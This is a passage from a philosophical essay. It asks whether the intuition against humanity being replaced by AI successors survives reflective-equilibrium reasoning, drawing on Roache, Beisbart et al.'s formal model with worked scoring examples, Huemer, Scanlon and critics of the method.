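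Roache and Clarke suspect that two mental shortcuts distort opinion about enhancement. People judge an outcome more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, and almost everyone has heard of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In June 2007 a Google search for the phrase returned about 21.3 million results, while few people had heard of the happier future that transhumanists describe. People also judge an outcome more likely when they dislike it. Both shortcuts probably affect opinions about AI successors, given how many films are about murderous robots. But because the shortcuts distort forecasts, they could explain why someone expects a succession to go badly, not why someone objects to one stipulated to go well.

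Roache and Clarke conclude that there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance". They want bioconservatives to look for the reasons behind the feeling and defend them in public, where others can test them. They illustrate a drawback of this by quoting the conservative writer Yuval Levin. A taboo gets its authority from reverence, and it loses some of that reverence once its defenders have to argue for it like any other opinion. Levin nonetheless thought conservatives had no choice but to argue. Roache and Clarke agree. They expect repugnance to fade as enhancements become common, and liberal societies seldom ban what harms nobody else, so bioconservatives will lose if they don't argue.

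That prediction doesn't carry over neatly to succession. A person can take a memory drug without involving the neighbours, but humanity can't disappear while some of its members stay. So successionists can't just wait for individuals to choose. They also have to persuade people who don't share their feelings, and they need to reflect on their own views too. Roache and Savulescu, in *Enhancing Conservatism*, complain that bioliberals often dismiss conservative values and therefore understand their opponents poorly. Similarly, a successionist who treats repugnance as mere squeamishness will miss the grief and loyalty in it.

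In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett (2016) reach a similar view by asking what wisdom consists of. They think wise people train their feelings through long reflection and are willing to justify what they do. Such a person may treat repugnance as a reason to be careful, but not as grounds for ending the discussion. This is close to the weak reading of Kass.

People who reflect in this way may end up with a narrower judgement than they started with. Someone who first called replacement monstrous might find that they were mostly thinking of massacre, or of a planet run by unconscious machines. They may then bring to the search for principles only the judgement that human extinction would be a loss, even if humanity's successors were worthy.

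### Scoring two positions

Whether that narrower judgement survives depends on how a person trades it against a simpler theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model that makes such trade-offs explicit. A topic in the model is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. A person's position consists of a theory, which is a set of principles, and commitments, which are the sentences the person accepts. The model scores the position in three ways, and the highest score for each is 1:

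- Account (*A*) measures how closely the person's commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity (*S*) is higher when a theory implies more sentences with fewer principles.
- Faithfulness (*F*) measures how many of the person's starting judgements survive.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

*Z* = *α*<sub>A</sub>*A* + *α*<sub>S</sub>*S* + *α*<sub>F</sub>*F*

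A person picks the theory that scores best given their current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always ends.

A welfare theory of succession says only that people should bring about the most wellbeing, and someone who adopts it drops the intuition against replacement. A preservation theory adds that keeping what exists has value, which makes the theory more complicated but saves the intuition. The scores below are illustrative.

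| Position | *A* | *S* | *F* | Total with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Total with weights 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory, intuition dropped | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Preservation theory, intuition kept | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

In their own examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for simplicity and 0.10 for faithfulness to one's starting judgements. The welfare theory wins with those weights because simplicity counts for much more than faithfulness. The other weights are invented, and they reverse the result. Both positions score 1 for account, so its weight doesn't affect which one wins. If that weight stays at 0.35, the preservation theory wins once the weight for faithfulness is above about 0.355.

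The scores in the table are more extreme than the paper's formulas would normally give. Those formulas are:

*S* = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences the theory implies)²

*F* = 1 − (number of starting judgements dropped or reversed / number of questions in the topic)²

A theory with a single principle always has an *S* of 1, so a score of 0.9 means the welfare theory must have several principles. An *F* of 0.75 means the person has abandoned starting judgements on half the questions in the topic, which is far more than one intuition. An *S* of 0.6 would fit a theory that needed 13 principles to answer 19 questions.

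A smaller example fits the formulas better. Suppose there are ten questions and each theory answers all of them. The welfare theory has one principle and requires dropping one starting judgement, so *S* is 1 and *F* is 0.99. The preservation theory has two principles and saves every judgement, so *S* is 0.99 and *F* is 1. With the paper's weights, the welfare theory wins by 0.999 to 0.9945. With the other weights, the preservation theory wins by 0.9985 to 0.995. One extra principle lowers *S* by as much as one lost judgement lowers *F*, so the outcome depends on whether simplicity or faithfulness has the greater weight.

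The result changes if giving up the intuition means giving up other judgements too. Someone who accepts the welfare theory may also have to give up the judgement that a family shouldn't put down its old dog to make room for a livelier puppy, and the judgement that nobody should break up *David* to make a finer statue. With three judgements lost, *F* falls to 0.91, because the formula squares the proportion lost and three losses therefore lower *F* by nine times as much as one. The welfare theory then scores 0.991, below the preservation theory's 0.9945, even with the paper's weights.

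For people who want to keep the intuition, the model's most useful lesson may be that a feeling about the end of humanity is harder to give up for a simpler theory when it belongs to a wider pattern of attachment. Successionists can reply that the pattern is an illusion. A consequentialist may be able to explain the judgement about *David* by counting historical significance as part of a statue's value. The expanded welfare theory would then require giving up fewer judgements, but it would also be less simple, and its defender would have to explain why the historical significance of humanity doesn't count.

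One of the paper's simulations shows how an isolated judgement can disappear. The simulated person adopted a broad principle that explained most of their starting judgements, and kept one judgement it didn't explain by adding that judgement to their theory as a separate principle. At the next revision they dropped the separate principle because the theory was simpler without it. Then they dropped the judgement too, because nothing in the theory supported it. A conviction that humanity must continue could be lost in the same way if no broader principle supports it.

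The model counts every judgement equally, so a deep conviction about the survival of humanity has no more influence than a mild opinion. Beisbart and colleagues say they could add degrees of conviction but left them out to keep the model simple. They also model only narrow equilibrium, which excludes background theories, although they suggest ways to include these as fixed constraints.

They don't say how to choose the weights, either. The right weights might be part of the method, depend on the topic, or be up to each person. If they are up to each person, the model can't determine whether someone should keep the intuition, because the result depends on how much that person already values keeping their starting judgements. One reason to value keeping them is that they have some credibility of their own. The model's arithmetic can't establish how much credibility they have, which is what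 the track record and the debunking arguments were supposed to do.

### Whether coherence only tidies up prejudice

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that being confident of a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. A set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. A white American in 1958 who was horrified by interracial marriage could have reached narrow equilibrium by finding a principle of racial separation that matched his opinions about marriage, schools and housing and made his prejudice look like a theory.

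Singer similarly distrusts evolved reactions, such as the reluctance to push a man off a footbridge, and thinks philosophers are wrong to test theories against them. On this view, the judgement that humanity should continue ought not to count against the welfare theory at all.

Defenders of the method answer both of them by appealing to wide equilibrium. The white American would have had to consider arguments for equality, evidence about what Black people were actually like, and an account of how his feelings served his own group. Folke Tersman argues that the method can also take in Singer's evidence about evolution. People can treat that evidence as a background theory and revise the judgements it undermines, or they can exclude those judgements as distorted. They can treat debunking evidence about tribalism or status quo bias in the same way. Someone who took this evidence seriously might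 keep the judgement that humanity should continue but hold it less firmly, or replace it with one that doesn't depend on disliking outsiders.

This answer has limits, because knowing about a bias doesn't always remove it. In an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Someone who reads Shiller's argument before Williams's story about the aliens might settle on a different view from someone who reads the story first. People can at least reread the cases in a different order and see whether their judgements change.

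Another remedy is to consult people who aren't committed to a moral theory. Philosophers' intuitions may have adapted to the principles they like, so a welfare-maximiser's lack of repugnance at succession provides little independent evidence. Baderin proposes testing principles against the public's judgements about particular cases. For succession, this would require a survey that nobody seems to have run.

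Kelly and McGrath think the problem begins with how reflective equilibrium chooses its starting judgements. Rawls selects these by the person's state of mind and not by their content, so the judgement that people ought to kill at random would qualify if someone made it calmly, knowledgeably and disinterestedly. Consistency with the person's other beliefs would not be enough to make it reasonable. They conclude that the method needs reasonable starting points as well as coherence.

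Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough* that critics concentrate too much on starting points. They think the method is stronger if people examine suspect judgements during the process than if they discard them beforehand. Another reply compares someone with an unshakeable commitment to random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow the usual procedures and still reach unreasonable findings. The comparison is fair, but it partly concedes the objection, because it implies that careful procedure can't correct a bad enough starting point in ethics any more than it can in science.

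Kelly and McGrath's example is easy because everyone agrees that random killing is wrong, but people disagree about succession. Page's reported charge of speciesism implies that preferring humanity is an unreasonable starting point, while Williams thought the preference needed no further justification. If reflective equilibrium admitted only reasonable judgements, we would have to settle this dispute before starting. It is better to admit both judgements and work out what each commits a person to.

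Singer's final complaint is that a method which can absorb every criticism is "close to vacuous". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts this but says that the method still forbids anyone to declare a class of judgements justified before the process starts, or to exclude a class of considered judgements from it. Kass, on the strong reading, breaks the first rule by giving repugnance in crucial cases an authority that argument can hardly challenge, and Singer breaks the second by refusing to consider intuitions about particular cases.

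### Huemer's preference for abstract intuitions

Huemer agrees with Singer that many intuitions are biased, but he thinks ethics has to rely on intuitions of some kind. He would look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrust those that are specific to one culture, favour the person who has them, or encourage behaviour likely to spread that person's genes.

He defends coherence with an example in which a detective separately interviews six witnesses who saw the getaway car from a robbery. Two report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the detective can be fairly sure that the shared number is correct, because two people would hardly make the same mistake by chance. So reflection can improve on unreliable intuitions, and Brandt's objection is weaker than it seems. But the detective's reasoning fails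 if the two witnesses had already discussed the number with each other. Intuitions about preserving one's family, one's language and one's species fit together well, but a single habit of attachment may produce them all. If so, their agreement provides less support than the number of cases suggests.

The intuition against replacement does badly on some of Huemer's tests. It favours the people who have it, and having children spreads their genes. Huemer says natural selection would produce the belief that humans matter far more than other species, whether or not it was true. The intuition does better on the test for cultural bias, judging by studies of attitudes to extinction in the United States and China, though those studies didn't ask about successors.

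Huemer mostly prefers abstract intuitions to intuitions about specific cases. People have weaker emotions about abstract principles, and natural selection is unlikely to have shaped opinions about them, since our distant ancestors did little abstract reasoning. This seems to favour the welfare theory, whose central principle is very abstract.

But Huemer admits that abstract intuitions can mislead too, because people accept a generalisation that fits the cases they think of and only later notice an exception. His example is the principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins fire at the same man. The first bullet causes his death, yet without it the second would have killed him a moment later. "Always bring about the most wellbeing" may be another such generalisation, and the replacement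 of humanity may be an exception that people had not considered when they accepted it.

The abstract intuitions that Huemer trusts most are formal ones, which restrict how judgements can fit together without specifying what is good or bad. One is that if a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Another is that adding something valuable to a situation improves it, provided that this creates nothing bad and doesn't remove or reduce anything of value. This second principle supports creating happy artificial minds alongside humanity, but not replacing humanity with them, because replacement removes something valuable. To justify replacement, a successionist needs a further principle that the gain outweighs the loss, which is not a formal principle. Huemer's method therefore makes the intuition against replacement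 less secure without giving the case for replacement the kind of premise he trusts most.

### Opposite positions that are both stable

Two careful people could follow the method and reach opposite conclusions, perhaps because they start from different judgements or give simplicity a different weight. They might diverge even if they start from the same place. In one of the simulations by Beisbart and colleagues, two incompatible principles each explained an equal share of the starting judgements. The two resulting positions were equally good, and a random choice decided which one the simulated person reached.

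More discussion wouldn't necessarily lead such people to agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community using reflective equilibrium. Every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. If real people are similar, lasting disagreement about succession doesn't show that one side has failed to think the question through.

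Scanlon recommends that people in this situation retrace their reasoning to find where they diverged. Suppose a successionist and an opponent discover that they agree about everything except whether machines can be conscious. Their disagreement is then mostly about a fact, and research might settle it. But if they diverged because only one of them was willing to give up the judgement about *David* for a simpler theory, no experiment will settle it. Each can ask whether the other's choice was a mistake. If neither can find a mistake, Scanlon would say that both may be justified in what they believe.

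People can be justified in a view and still be wrong. If there is a moral truth about replacement that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, at least one of the two is mistaken, and the stability of their views doesn't show which. If Street is right that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, each might be right about what they have reason to want.

If careful people can reach opposite equilibria, others also learn less from where any one of them ends up. Suppose that 70% of careful people would keep the intuition if replacement were wrong, and 60% would keep it if replacement were permissible, because they started with it and were reluctant to give it up. Learning that one such person kept it gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, which raises a 50% credence that replacement is wrong to about 54%. Others would learn more from someone who had changed sides, in either direction,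 and could say which argument persuaded them.

People can agree about what to do without reaching the same equilibrium. Rawls argued in his later work that citizens with different moral outlooks can accept the same political principles for different reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. A successionist who cares only about wellbeing and an opponent who wants humanity to last could both reject a replacement that was violent, or one whose successors might feel nothing. They would still disagree about a peaceful replacement by conscious successors, but they don't have to settle that disagreement to oppose the other two kinds.
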